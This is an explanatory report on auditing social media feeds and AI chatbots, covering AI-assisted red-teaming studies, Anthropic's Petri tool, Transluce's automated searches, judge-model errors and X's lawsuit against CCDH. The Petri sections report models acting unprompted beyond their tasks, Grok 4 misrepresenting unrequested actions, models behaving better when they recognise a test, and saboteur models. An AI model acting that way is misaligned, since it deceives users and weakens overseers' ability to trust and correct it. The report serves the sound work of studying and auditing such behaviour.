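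One way the agents' feeds differed from real users' feeds was that they had a smaller share of left-leaning posts. In the real users' chronological feeds, 32 percent of posts were liberal and about 15 percent conservative, while the agents saw 6.5 percent left-leaning and 14.9 percent right-leaning posts. Part of the difference must come from labeling, because Morosini and colleagues labeled many political posts neutral and Gauthier and colleagues labeled almost none that way. The agents' new accounts and reliance on X's suggestions may explain some of the rest.

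Relative increases in the real feeds also need careful comparison across groups of users, because they depend on the starting share. Among the political posts that Democrats saw, the conservative share rose from 5.4 percent in the chronological feed to 9.3 percent in the algorithmic one, an increase of 3.9 percentage points, or 72 percent in relative terms. For Republicans and independents, it rose from 52.4 to 54.2 percent, an increase of 1.8 percentage points, or 3 percent in relative terms.

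Experiments with people can also measure whether a feed changes what they think. In a study published in *Science* in 2025, Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to rearrange the feeds of 1,256 users for a week in the summer of 2024. The extension moved posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes far down some users' feeds, and those users' feelings toward the opposing party warmed by 2.1 degrees on a 100-degree scale. Another group saw more such posts, and their feelings cooled by 2.5 degrees.

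*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative algorithms on 9,386 users of X, Facebook and Reddit over six months around the 2024 election. Together the algorithms reduced an index of hostility between the parties by about 0.03 standard deviations, a very small effect. Time spent on X rose by about 20 seconds a day. Real participants are also hard to keep. More than 17,000 people installed the study's extension, but only 3,739 answered the final survey.

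Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed and paid them to stay on it. Hostility between the parties did not change, perhaps because switching feeds is a much milder change than removing most hostile posts, as Piccardi and colleagues did. But among the 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithmic one became more conservative on some questions. For example, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations of Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favorably. Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect.

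Whom people follow may explain this. Users who switched the algorithm on began following conservative activists, whose posts then also appeared in their chronological Following feeds. Gauthier and colleagues caution that people who had chosen the chronological feed may also differ from others in unmeasured ways. If they are right about following, comparing a longtime user's two feeds understates the algorithm's influence, because the Following feed already includes some accounts the algorithm promoted. The persona agents could not reproduce this process because they followed only 13 authors in 243,259 decisions, which left the accounts in their Following feeds almost unchanged.

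## What AI help changed when 71 people tested a shopping chatbot

The persona agents on X did all the testing. AI can also help human testers by suggesting what to try, pointing out possible faults and drafting reports. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) had 71 students test a shopping chatbot with and without this help. The students reported many more failures with help, but they submitted almost all of the AI's draft reports unedited.

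The researchers made the chatbot by giving Google's Gemini 2.5 model short instructions to be helpful and recommend products in three to five sentences. It was not a commercial product, though three of the paper's eight authors work at eBay. Real shopping sites may add filters and product data, so the failure rates below don't apply to them.

### Who does what

The researchers divided an audit into six steps, which they based partly on *WeAudit* (2025) and partly on 15 meetings with three people who had audited AI systems for online shopping.

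| Step | The AI's part | The person's part |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a test | Proposes three messages to send | Picks one, edits it or writes another |
| Read the reply | None | Decides whether to continue |
| Look for failures | Flags a possible failure, its type and its risk level | Confirms or dismisses the flag |
| Report | Drafts three or four sentences | Edits and submits the report |
| Combine reports | Groups them by strategy, failure type and product | None |
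| Review | None | Company staff decide which findings matter |

Park and colleagues call the four AI components agents, though each is the same Gemini model with different instructions. One of them, the Detector, is a judge model, meaning a language model that scores whether a tested system's output is a failure. The researchers wanted it to flag problems for people without deciding for them. A person reading many answers can easily miss a dangerous sentence, but whether a sentence is harmful may depend on who is asking and why.

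To test for racial bias, for example, a tester could send one of the tool's sample messages, in which a Black woman asks for an outfit for an interview at a corporate law firm. The tester could then make the same request in a new conversation without mentioning race. This repeats the résumé experiment with shoppers instead of job applicants. If the chatbot recommended noticeably different clothes, the tester could report possible bias, and the drafting agent would write it up.

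However, the tool supports this kind of paired test poorly. Because a chatbot's answers vary, a tester would have to send each message many times, but the Detector analyzes one conversation at a time and cannot compare two. Putting both messages in the same conversation wouldn't work either, because the chatbot had instructions not to repeat earlier recommendations word for word. The researchers also used a language model to sort the students' messages by strategy. They told it to count even a single request for a gift for "my wife in tech" as a paired test, so their figures don't show how many students compared two shoppers.

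### Twelve minutes each way

The students were taking the same course at an American university, and most had never deliberately tried to make an AI system fail. In February 2026 they watched a short demonstration in class, then had 12 minutes alone and 12 minutes with AI help to find as many failures as they could. Thirty-five worked alone first and 36 started with AI help, so practice should not have favored either condition much.

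In the table, a test is one message and the chatbot's reply, and it succeeds if the student concludes that the chatbot failed.

| | Without AI help | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | 248 | 310 |
| Successful tests | 11 (4.4%) | 51 (16.5%) |
| Average success rate per student | 4.0% | 14.2% |
| Students with at least one success | 9 | 32 |
| Strategies tried per student | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Product categories per student | 2.5 | 3.1 |
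| Kinds of failure looked for per student | 2.4 | 2.6 |

The average per student gives everyone equal weight, whether they ran two tests or eleven. Thirty-five students found nothing with or without AI help. Among the other 36, the success rate was higher with help for 30 and lower for 6, a split that would rarely occur by chance.

Students also tried a wider range of strategies and products with AI help, though this may be mostly because they ran more tests. Tests rose by 25 percent, strategies per student by about 32 percent and product categories by 24 percent. Students also found slightly more kinds of failure, but this could easily be due to chance.

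Even without help, the students as a group had tried every strategy and looked for all eight kinds of failure. The AI's suggestions spread the strategies among more students, raising the median number using a given strategy from 10 to 21.5. Suggestions like these are probably more useful to a company with three testers than to a volunteer audit with hundreds, where someone is likely to think of each strategy anyway.

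Students could choose whether to use the AI's suggestions. Thirty-three sent only suggested messages, 21 sent only their own and 17 sent both. Twenty-four said the suggestions gave them ideas they might not have had, while six said the suggestions narrowed their thinking. One of the six noticed that their own messages began to follow a similar style to the AI's after they had used a few of its suggestions.

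### Agreement with the Detector

The Detector flagged a failure in 275 of the 310 assisted tests. In 264 of these, or 96 percent, the student recorded the same category of failure, such as bias or privacy. Students submitted 150 of the 160 reports drafted for them without changing a word. The median report was 52 words with help and 16 without. Some students felt less involved in the longer reports, and one said they "didn't spend much time actually thinking about it".

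Students agreed with the Detector 264 times but reported only 51 successes. The paper does not reconcile these figures directly, but its appendix shows that they measure different things. The 264 matches concern only the category label. To count successes, the researchers had another language model, GPT-5.2, extract each student's conclusion from their comments and report. A student could label a test "bias" and still write that the chatbot had handled the request well. At least 213 of the 264 matches must have come from tests that did not count as successes.

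The severity ratings also suggest that students in both conditions often labeled the failure they were looking for, whether or not they found it. With AI help, they rated 133 tests High or Critical but judged only 51 successful. Without it, they rated 35 tests that highly and judged 11 successful. The 96 percent figure therefore probably overstates how often students accepted the Detector's verdict that something had gone wrong.

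The unedited drafts are harder to explain. Only 35 tests had no flag, so if each report covered a different test, at least 115 of the unedited drafts covered a flagged test, more than twice the number of successes. Perhaps many of these drafts said the chatbot had behaved acceptably, or students contradicted them in their comments. GPT-5.2 may also have misread some conclusions.

### How much of the gain is real

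The student's own verdict determined whether a test succeeded, and students with AI help had usually seen the Detector's opinion before giving it. No independent expert checked the chatbot's answers. Let $f$ be the share of tests that make the chatbot fail, $d$ the chance that a student recognizes a failure, and $e$ the chance that a student calls an acceptable answer a failure. The reported success rate is then

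$$fd+(1-f)e.$$

AI help could have raised any of these three quantities. If 4.4 percent of tests caused real failures in both conditions and students always recognized them, the reported rate would still rise to about 16 percent if the Detector led students to call one in eight acceptable answers a failure. The tests themselves would be no better. If instead 16.5 percent of tests caused real failures in both conditions and students working alone recognized only about a quarter of them, the whole gain would come from noticing more real failures, which is a large benefit.

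Even the messages that students wrote themselves succeeded more often when AI help was available, 12.9 percent of the time compared with 4.4 percent without it. Messages the AI suggested succeeded 19.1 percent of the time, but the difference between 12.9 and 19.1 percent could be due to chance. Park and colleagues think students may have learned from the suggestions how to write better tests, and some students said they had. The Detector could also have produced this pattern by changing how students judged the replies. Students got all the AI tools together, so the experiment can't separate these explanations.

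Some of the gain is probably real. A few messages were ordinary shopping requests, such as for a gift under $50, and suggestions should help people avoid tests so unlikely to expose a fault. But the study doesn't show that AI help more than tripled the number of real failures found. Park and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest having experts judge the conversations without knowing which students had help. This would not be a large job, since there were only 558 tests, most of them a single message and a short reply.

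### Why people defer

People who often agree with an AI may be deferring to it, or the AI may be right. To tell the difference, researchers need people who judge the same material without seeing the AI's answer. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) included such a control group in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, where they asked 410 people to label excerpts from community conversations by theme, with five people labeling each excerpt. Without help, the majority's labels overlapped with GPT-4's by 40 percent. When people saw GPT-4's suggestions first, the overlap rose to between 81 and 87 percent, depending on how the suggestions appeared on the screen.

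The researchers then scored GPT-4 against the human labels on a scale from 0 to 1. It scored 0.47 against the labels people chose alone and 0.79 against those they chose after seeing its suggestions. The same model looked much more accurate because people had copied it. A company that uses assisted auditors' verdicts to measure its Detector's accuracy would have the same problem.

Effort matters too. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when doing so took extra work. Submitting a finished draft is easier than rewriting it, and Park's students had only 12 minutes.

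One remedy is to show people the AI's evidence but not its verdict. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tried several kinds of help for people checking facts in Gemini's answers, focusing on 280 sentences the AI fact-checker was unsure about. People who saw its verdict and reasoning did worse than unaided people on the sentences it had got wrong. When people saw only search results and quotations, their accuracy rose from 71 to 79 percent where the AI was right and did not fall where it was wrong.

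An audit tool could similarly highlight a suspicious sentence and quote the relevant safety rule, then ask the person to decide before showing the Detector's category and risk level. The benefit may not last, though. Once the fact-checkers had more practice, evidence alone no longer improved their accuracy, and showing them the AI's verdict, reasoning and confidence lowered it.

### Two other tools for human auditors

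*Vipera* (Huang, Eslami and colleagues, 2025) also found that AI suggestions led people to explore more. In the study, 24 people audited an image generator in 15-minute sessions with different versions of a tool. With AI suggestions, they tried more prompts and looked at more features of the pictures, such as the gender of the people shown. However, they bookmarked fewer findings per prompt with the full version (0.8) than with the basic one (1.2). Everyone used the basic version first and the full version last, so they may have had fewer new things left to find by the end.

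In the full version, participants kept more control over the prompts than over the criteria for judging pictures. The AI wrote 51 percent of the prompts and 78 percent of the criteria. It also labeled the pictures. Many participants noticed mistakes in these labels, but only about half tried to correct them, and many trusted wrong results.

In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) studied 11 professionals who test AI systems for companies. Participants wrote descriptions of users, and a tool rewrote test messages to suit each description. All but one participant described themselves at least once, and some also invented characters, such as a spy. Participants who edited the rewritten messages more often had more successes. The correlation was 0.79, where 1 is a perfect relationship, but with only 11 people the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.94. Someone who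 keeps editing also gets more attempts, so the correlation doesn't prove that editing improved each message.

Participants used the tool's suggestions mainly to get new ideas, and several thought of approaches the suggestions hadn't mentioned. They were experienced testers with about half an hour to use the tool, while Park's students were mostly beginners with 12 minutes. This may partly explain why the experienced testers treated the AI's output as a starting point.

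### What companies need from a report

Park and colleagues also interviewed four people who evaluate AI systems at or with one e-commerce company. Each spent about an hour trying a later version of the tool, reading some of the students' reports, and exploring a dashboard that combined them.

Interviewees wanted to know how much testing lay behind each finding. Ten failures in 12 tests call for a different response than ten in 500, so the dashboard includes unsuccessful tests as well as successful ones. One interviewee wanted to see each category's success rate without opening long lists. Another asked who had taken part in the audit and what the broad label "safety" covered.

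The interviewees disagreed about what to look at first. One started with the category that had the most failures and asked whether the model or a missing filter was at fault. Another would forward privacy and fairness problems however rare they were, and a third put severity before frequency. Students rated 43 percent of tests High or Critical with AI help and 14 percent without it, so a company that sorted reports by severity might put the assisted ones at the top even if the underlying faults were no worse.

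Before acting on a finding, the interviewees also wanted to be able to repeat the test after a fix. This requires the exact messages in order, the surrounding conversation and the reason for calling the result a failure. One repeat is not enough. If a message causes a failure 20 percent of the time and the fix does nothing, the chance that $n$ repeats all look fine is

$$0.8^n.$$

A single repeat would wrongly suggest success 80 percent of the time. It takes 14 repeats to bring that below 5 percent.

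The interviewees wanted to evaluate the auditing agents as well as the chatbot. One described the job as managing "the red teaming agents", AI systems that attack another system to find its faults. Interviewees asked when the agents' strategies had last been updated and worried that the suggested tests would become too similar. The agents and the chatbot all used Gemini 2.5 models in this experiment, so they may have shared blind spots. Park and colleagues recommend recording which version of each agent a company used, which parts of a report the AI wrote and what the person changed. Without these records, a company that replaced its Detector between two audits could mistake a drop in flags for an improvement in its chatbot.

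## Petri and other AI agents that test chatbots on their own

In the shopping chatbot experiment, AI suggested messages and flagged possible failures, but students still ran the tests. In October 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released a free tool called Petri that automates the testing as well. A person first writes an instruction. One language model (the auditor) then converses with a second (the target), and a third (the judge) scores the conversation. The person reads the transcripts at the end.

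### One instruction from start to finish

Meridian Labs' *Running Audits*, part of the tool's current documentation, gives a harmless sample instruction: "See if the target can infer its cutoff date". A model's cutoff date is when its training data ends. An audit based on this instruction might go as follows.

1. The researcher chooses a model for each of the three roles and gives Petri the instruction.
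2. The auditor plans a scenario. It can write the target's system prompt, which is the set of standing instructions a company gives its chatbot, and invent tools for the target to use. Here it might set up a general assistant without a search engine, so that the target can't look up the answer.
3. The auditor plays the user. *First audit*, a tutorial for an earlier version, suggests inferring the date from the target's confidence about events. The auditor could ask about news from one month after another, notice where the answers become vague, and then ask the target to estimate its cutoff. If the target uses one of the invented tools, the auditor makes up the result.
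4. If the target refuses to guess, the auditor can rewind the conversation to an earlier point and try another approach. By default it has 30 turns.
5. The judge reads the whole transcript, including the abandoned branches, and scores it from 1 to 10 on a list of behaviors. For each score above 1, it writes a short explanation that cites particular messages.
6. The researcher sorts the transcripts by score and reads the most worrying ones. In this case, they would also compare the target's estimate with the date its developer has published.

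Petri can run many instructions at once. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* lists more than 170 built-in scenarios and 38 scoring dimensions, and researchers can add their own.

### What Anthropic found

Anthropic's first study used 111 instructions covering behaviors such as deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), help with harmful requests and attempts to avoid being shut down. Anthropic counted 14 target models, though its chart shows 13. On a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better, average scores for misaligned behavior ranged from about 0.15 to 0.44. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini had the lowest scores, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 and GPT-4o had the highest.

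Scores for specific behaviors were much lower. No model averaged more than 0.03 for encouraging a user's delusions, for example. But suppose only 5 of the 111 instructions gave the target a chance to do this, and it scored 0.5 on those and 0 on the rest. Its average would be

$$\frac{5\times0.5}{111}\approx0.023,$$

even though it did badly whenever the subject came up. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) acknowledges that the mix of instructions is largely arbitrary and says the scores are mainly useful for comparing models.

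Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first overall, slightly ahead of GPT-5, in a test designed and run by its developer, Anthropic. Anthropic noted that Sonnet 4.5 tended to speculate about whether it was being tested, which makes its score harder to compare with the other models' scores.

One of the study's experiments changed a single detail at a time, like a paired test. The auditor gave each target a routine job at an invented company, such as summarizing documents for a meeting, and hid evidence of wrongdoing in the files. Some targets tried to report the wrongdoing without being asked. Anthropic considers this generally inappropriate for current models, because they often see only part of a situation and misunderstand it.

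Seven models went through the original scenario and four variations. Scores usually fell furthest when the model no longer had instructions to act independently. GPT-5's score, for example, dropped from about 0.25 to below 0.05. Scores also fell when the company's leaders were not involved in the wrongdoing. But some models tried to raise the alarm even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as putting sugar in candy or dumping clean water into the ocean. Anthropic suggests that the models may have been following a familiar story more than trying to prevent harm.

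### Later versions and a new owner

Petri 2.0, released in January 2026, added 70 scenarios, for a total of 181. Anthropic ran each one with two auditors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, and had three judges from different companies score every transcript. This produced 362 conversations and 1,086 sets of scores per target. The scores are less informative than 1,086 separate tests would be, because they all come from the same 181 scenarios.

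Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best. Grok 4 had an unusually high score for deceiving users. It would take an action nobody had requested and then misrepresent what it had done when the auditor asked.

In May 2026 Anthropic released a third version of Petri and handed its development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds tools for evaluating AI. Anthropic said the move would help keep Petri independent of any AI company. Meridian Labs works on Petri with the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that also uses it to test whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

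The third version also connects Petri to Bloom, a tool for studying one behavior in depth instead of many at once. Anthropic used Bloom to build tests for four behaviors, including self-preservation, and ran them on 16 models. Designing and generating the tests took only a few days.

### Transluce's search for strange behavior

Petri starts from an instruction, so it mostly looks for faults that someone has already imagined. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, builds investigator agents that search for prompts that trigger a fault. 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* describes agents that Transluce trained through reinforcement learning to write realistic prompts that bring out a chosen behavior. The agent earns a reward when a prompt succeeds, so it gradually learns which prompts work.

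In July 2026 Transluce published *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), a catalog of odd behavior that its automated searches had found in six open-weight models, which anyone can download. One search method used information from inside the model to evolve prompts toward a behavior. The other generated and tested huge numbers of prompts using only black-box access. The catalog contains more than 1,300 patterns of behavior and 175,000 transcripts.

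Some of the behavior was dangerous, such as encouraging self-harm, and some was merely strange. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered in Russian when asked in English whether to throw one person off an overcrowded lifeboat to save the rest, and Chowdhury and colleagues do not know why.

They resampled many replies to estimate how often each behavior occurred. Some behaviors appeared in about 1 percent of replies and others in nearly all of them. At a rate of 1 percent, someone would have to send the same prompt 299 times to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the behavior. A script can do this easily, but a user who came across the behavior by accident would have trouble showing it to anyone else.

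The catalog can't show how often users encounter these behaviors. The overall rate is

$$P(\text{behavior})=\sum_x P(x)\,P(\text{behavior}\mid x),$$

where $x$ stands for each prompt that people might send. Resampling estimates the second factor, the chance of the behavior given a prompt. The first factor, how often people send that prompt, is usually visible only in a company's logs.

### When judges are wrong

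An automated search that is rewarded whenever the judge reports a failure will find prompts that the judge wrongly counts as failures. Transluce's first judge for self-harm, for example, counted "applying ice to skin" as a harmful recommendation. To correct such errors, people labeled transcripts by hand, and an AI agent revised the judge's list of yes-or-no questions until the judge's answers consistently matched the human labels.

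In *CUAAudit*, Sumyk and Kosovan (2026) measured judges' errors on a narrower question: whether an AI agent had completed a computer task. They gave five models that can read images the written task and a screenshot taken after the agent's attempt, then compared each model's answers with the official results from three sets of tasks. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Judge | macOSWorld | Windows Agent Arena | OSWorld |
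|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 71% | 77% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89% | 75% | 79% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 87% | 68% | 73% |
| InternVL-2-8B | 85% | 69% | 72% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 82% | 66% | 68% |

All five judges are old models, so current ones may do better. The judges also disagreed with one another. Sumyk and Kosovan measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. It is

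$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is how often the judges agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. Across all pairs and task sets, kappa ranged from 0.54 to 0.76.

Agreement between two judges doesn't mean that both are right. On the Windows tasks, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a kappa of 0.66. If each answered "done" half the time, they disagreed on 17 percent of tasks. GPT-4o was wrong on 29 percent and Claude on 25 percent, so both must have been wrong on

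$$\frac{29+25-17}{2}=18.5$$

percent. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on only about 7 percent. The evidence itself may explain some of the shared errors, since a final screenshot doesn't always show whether a task succeeded. A third judge looking at the same screenshot might not help.

Judging is even harder when failures are rare. Suppose 1 percent of transcripts contain a real failure, and a judge correctly classifies 90 percent of the transcripts with failures and 90 percent of those without. In 1,000 transcripts, it will flag 9 real failures and 99 harmless conversations, so only about one flag in twelve is correct.

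For this reason, people still need to read transcripts. In one test of Anthropic's auditing process, the automated auditor exposed one of three saboteur models by itself, and a person who read some of the transcripts caught the other two. Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results* recommends first checking whether the auditor built a coherent scenario, whether the conversation got stuck in a loop, whether the target recognized the test and whether the setup was plausible. Reading the transcript before the judge's explanation may also help, since people tend to defer to an AI's verdict.

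### Auditors with the target's blind spots

An AI auditor may overlook the same faults as the model it tests, especially if both are versions of the same model. In WeirdChat, Gemma 4 31B was both the judge and one of the six models tested. The human labels reduce the risk that it failed to flag its own mistakes, but only for the kinds of mistakes that people checked.

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, express the problem mathematically. Suppose the target and the auditor each miss a fault with probability $p$, and the correlation between their misses is $\rho$. The chance that both miss it is

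$$p^2+\rho\,p(1-p).$$

If each misses 20 percent of faults, 4 percent of faults escape both when their errors are independent, and 12 percent do when the correlation is 0.5. When the correlation is 1, both miss the same 20 percent, so the auditor finds no faults that the other missed.

Adding more auditors helps less than it might seem. If every pair has the same correlation, $n$ auditors are worth only

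$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand auditors are worth fewer than two. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine judges from seven model families carried roughly two independent votes. Petri 2.0's three judges came from three companies, which should reduce shared errors but won't eliminate them.

Ghanem and Al-Bander also model how well a company's conventional internal audit of an AI agent would work. Their example audit uses a human team, a second AI agent from the same model family and logs from the model's provider. They calculate that it would reveal 5.9 percent of the faults it could in principle detect. This figure was not measured, and it depends on several assumptions, including that 90 percent of the second agent's misses share a cause with the audited agent's own, and that the internal team has a 60 percent chance of reporting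 a fault.

A person can repeat important checks and shares none of the target's software, though people and models may still find the same cases difficult. Ordinary code can check for some faults without relying on a language model's judgment. For example, a short program can detect that a reply is in Russian.

### Targets that recognize a test

A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would with real users. To make recognition less likely, Anthropic added a classifier to Petri 2.0 that reviews each message from the auditor and sends back anything implausible for rewriting. Researchers also revised the instructions by hand. They added specific names and places, removed statements that nobody was watching, made opportunities for bad behavior subtler, and moved them later in the conversation.

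On Claude models, the new instructions alone reduced signs of test recognition by a median of 21.7 percent, the classifier alone by 37.2 percent, and the two together by 47.3 percent. These figures cover only cases where the model wrote that it suspected a test. Anthropic expects the changes to reduce unspoken recognition too, but has no firm evidence of how much.

Rates of misaligned behavior stayed about the same for most models. Several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, but the transcripts suggest that some had missed the opportunities, which were now hidden among ordinary material. A better score therefore doesn't always mean that the model noticed an opportunity and chose not to act on it.

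*Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* describes an attempt to make audits more realistic by giving the auditor a prompt generator. The generator's individual prompts were hard to distinguish from real users' messages, but long audits did not become more realistic.

### The model and the product

Anthropic ran all the tests in its first study through a public API, which lets developers send messages directly to a model. The chatbot people use may have a different system prompt, a search tool, safety filters and a memory of earlier conversations. An audit through the API may therefore find harmful answers that a filter would stop in the chatbot. It will also miss faults caused by the company's system prompt if the auditor has written a different one.

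Petri usually shows how a model might behave in a range of invented products. This helps a developer choose a model, but it is weaker evidence about any particular service. The persona agents on X, by contrast, used the real product, and the Instacart volunteers looked at the prices shoppers saw.

Meridian Labs offers an add-on called Dish that narrows the gap. Dish runs the target inside its real software, with its usual system prompt and tools, while the auditor interacts with it as a human user would. So far Dish works with coding agents, not consumer chatbots.

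### Auditing on the public's behalf

These tools could let a newspaper, consumer group or regulator test a chatbot every night and publish any changes. Ghanem and Al-Bander note that organizations' internal auditors have begun using agents to test controls continuously instead of sampling them. Anthropic argues that no single organization can find every way AI systems might fail and wants a wider community to do the testing. Transluce says it aims to build public technology for overseeing AI. These general aims don't include a budget for a public service, so its cost has to be estimated.

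Meridian Labs says a full run of Petri usually takes a few hours and costs a "non-trivial" amount. The auditor is typically the most expensive part because it rereads the conversation at every turn. If each turn adds $k$ tokens (words or parts of words), then over $n$ turns the auditor reads about

$$k\,\frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

tokens. With 1,000 tokens per turn and 30 turns, that is 465,000 tokens for one scenario and 79 million for 170 scenarios. At an illustrative price of $3 per million tokens, the auditor's reading would cost about $240 per run, or $87,000 a year for nightly tests of one service. The target, the judge and the auditor's own writing would add to this, while discounts for repeated text would reduce it.

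Running twenty scenarios once a week would be much cheaper, at about $1,450 a year on the same assumptions, and cutting the limit from 30 turns to 15 would save almost three-quarters of that. A local newspaper could probably afford to ask a few well-chosen questions regularly, but not to run everything Petri offers on every chatbot its readers use. The newspaper would also need someone to check the results. If it compared all 38 scores with the previous night's and used the usual 5 percent significance threshold, it could expect about two false alarms a night even if nothing had changed.

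Companies can shut out even auditors who have enough money. An auditor needs access to both the target and the model that does the auditing, and sometimes the same company supplies both. Meridian Labs warns that providers may block accounts that send too many harmful requests. Many providers also restrict one of Petri's methods, in which the auditing model writes the first words of a target's reply to see whether the target continues, so Meridian Labs now leaves this feature off by default.

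The group could use a downloaded open-weight model as the auditor without another company's permission, but would need suitable computers to run it. Meridian Labs also says that a weak auditor is the most common cause of disappointing results.

Agents that test live services need supervision as well, because Anthropic, Meta and Google confirmed in 2026 that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

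If the public is going to rely on these audits, it also needs to know how independent they are. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose grading each audit from 0 to 3 in three areas:

- Control of the auditor. Grades run from a company reviewing itself to an auditor that someone else appoints and pays, with enforceable rights of access.
- Shared technology. An auditor gets a low grade if it uses the same model, tools or safety filters as the target.
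- Evidence. An agent's own account of what it did gets the lowest grade. The highest grade goes to records made inside protected hardware or software that prevents the company from fabricating them.

The overall grade is the lowest of the three. If a journalist used one Claude model to audit another, the audit would get a low grade for shared technology, and paying for it independently would not raise the overall grade. Switching to an auditor from another company would improve the technology grade, but an outside auditor without a legal right of access still couldn't get the top grade for control. Outside auditors may also be unable to get the best evidence, because the company usually runs the hardware the target uses.

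## X's lawsuit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate

Most platforms give outside auditors no right of access, and their terms of service often forbid the methods auditors use. In July 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, the campaign group that later counted Grok's sexualized images, partly for breaking X's terms. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024, and X appealed.

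The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting CCDH Motion to Dismiss and Strike* (2024) describes two collections of data. The first was a small one for *Toxic Twitter*, a report published in February 2023. The Center chose ten accounts that Twitter had banned and that Elon Musk had reinstated after buying the company. Its researchers collected 9,615 public posts with SNScrape, a tool that runs searches on Twitter and saves the results. They estimated that the ten accounts would earn Twitter up to $19 million a year in advertising.

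The other data came from Brandwatch, a company that licenses posts from X for its customers to analyze. The Center was not a customer, but X alleged that the European Climate Foundation, a Dutch nonprofit that subscribed, had shared its login with the Center. The Center cited Brandwatch data in a 2021 report on opponents of Covid vaccines and in a 2022 article disputing Musk's claim that hate speech had fallen.

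X Corp. (2023) made four claims. It said the Center had broken its contract with X by scraping and had violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the US law against unauthorized access to computers, by using the login. The other two claims were that the Center had caused Brandwatch to break its contract with X. X put its losses at tens of millions of dollars or more and attributed them mainly to advertisers pausing their spending after reading the Center's work.

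X also said that the Center used small, hand-picked samples and ignored how many people saw each post. This criticism is partly fair, since ten notorious accounts can't show how common hate speech is on X. But the $19 million figure was only about those ten accounts. X did not sue for defamation, which would have required it to show that the Center had published something false.

### How terms of service bind an auditor

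The Center's American branch agreed to Twitter's terms when it opened an account in 2019. A contract can also form without anyone clicking to accept it. For example, X's developer agreement applies to anyone who accesses or uses the material it covers.

Someone who reads public pages without logging in may be in a better position. In January 2024 a judge found that Meta's terms did not prohibit logged-off scraping of public data, according to Techdirt's *Musk’s ExTwitter Fumbles Copyright Law, Loses Data Scraping Lawsuit* (2024). This is little help to auditors of personalized feeds, who usually need an account to see them.

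Twitter's terms had banned scraping without consent but allowed crawling (automated visits to pages) that followed the site's instructions. In September 2023, two months after suing the Center, X banned both "in any form, for any purpose" without written consent, as TechRadar's *Twitter's Terms of Service now bans AI data scraping* (2023) reports. X's developer rules also prohibit browser scripts, groups of accounts with the same purpose, and bots that pose as people. The persona-agent audit of X's feed could not have followed these rules.

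X's developer policy requires researchers to get the company's written permission before disclosing measurements of rule-breaking content on the platform. For example, a researcher who uses X's official data service to count hateful posts needs X's approval to publish the count.

When a user breaks a contract with a company, a court tries to put the company where it would have been if the user had kept the contract, but it awards only losses that the parties could reasonably have foreseen when they made it. In the classic case, *Hadley v. Baxendale* (1854), a mill owner hired a carrier to take a broken crankshaft to be copied, and the carrier delivered it late. The owner could not recover the mill's lost profits because he had not told the carrier that the mill would stand idle without the part.

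### Why the judge dismissed the case

Judge Charles Breyer wrote that the case was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech". He applied a California law against lawsuits that target speech on public issues. Under that law, the defendant first shows that the claims arise from such speech. The plaintiff must then show a reasonable probability of winning, or the judge strikes the claims. Breyer counted the data collection as newsgathering, which the law also covers. He treated whether the Center had broken a contract in collecting the data as a question for the second step.

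X's contract claim failed because the Center could not have foreseen in 2019 that Musk would buy Twitter and reinstate banned accounts, or that a report about those accounts would cost the company tens of millions of dollars. X's lawyers answered that the terms warn users that policies may change. Breyer replied that this argument would make the foreseeability requirement meaningless, since any change would count as foreseeable.

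The judge also relied on the First Amendment. A company can't avoid the strict rules for defamation by suing for breach of contract and then seeking damages for harm caused by the publication. The test is whether the company would have suffered the same loss if the defendant had published nothing. X's lawyers conceded that they had not alleged any loss of that kind.

Two earlier cases show which losses plaintiffs can recover from undercover investigators. After anti-abortion activists secretly recorded Planned Parenthood's staff, the organization recovered money it had spent on security, because it would probably have needed the protection even if the videos had never come out. The grocery chain Food Lion could not recover sales it lost when ABC broadcast an undercover investigation. ABC's reporters had used false résumés to get jobs in its stores, and the court held them liable for trespass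 and disloyalty but awarded only $2. Similarly, a court might find that auditors who open false accounts broke their contract with the platform, but still refuse to make them pay for losses caused by their findings.

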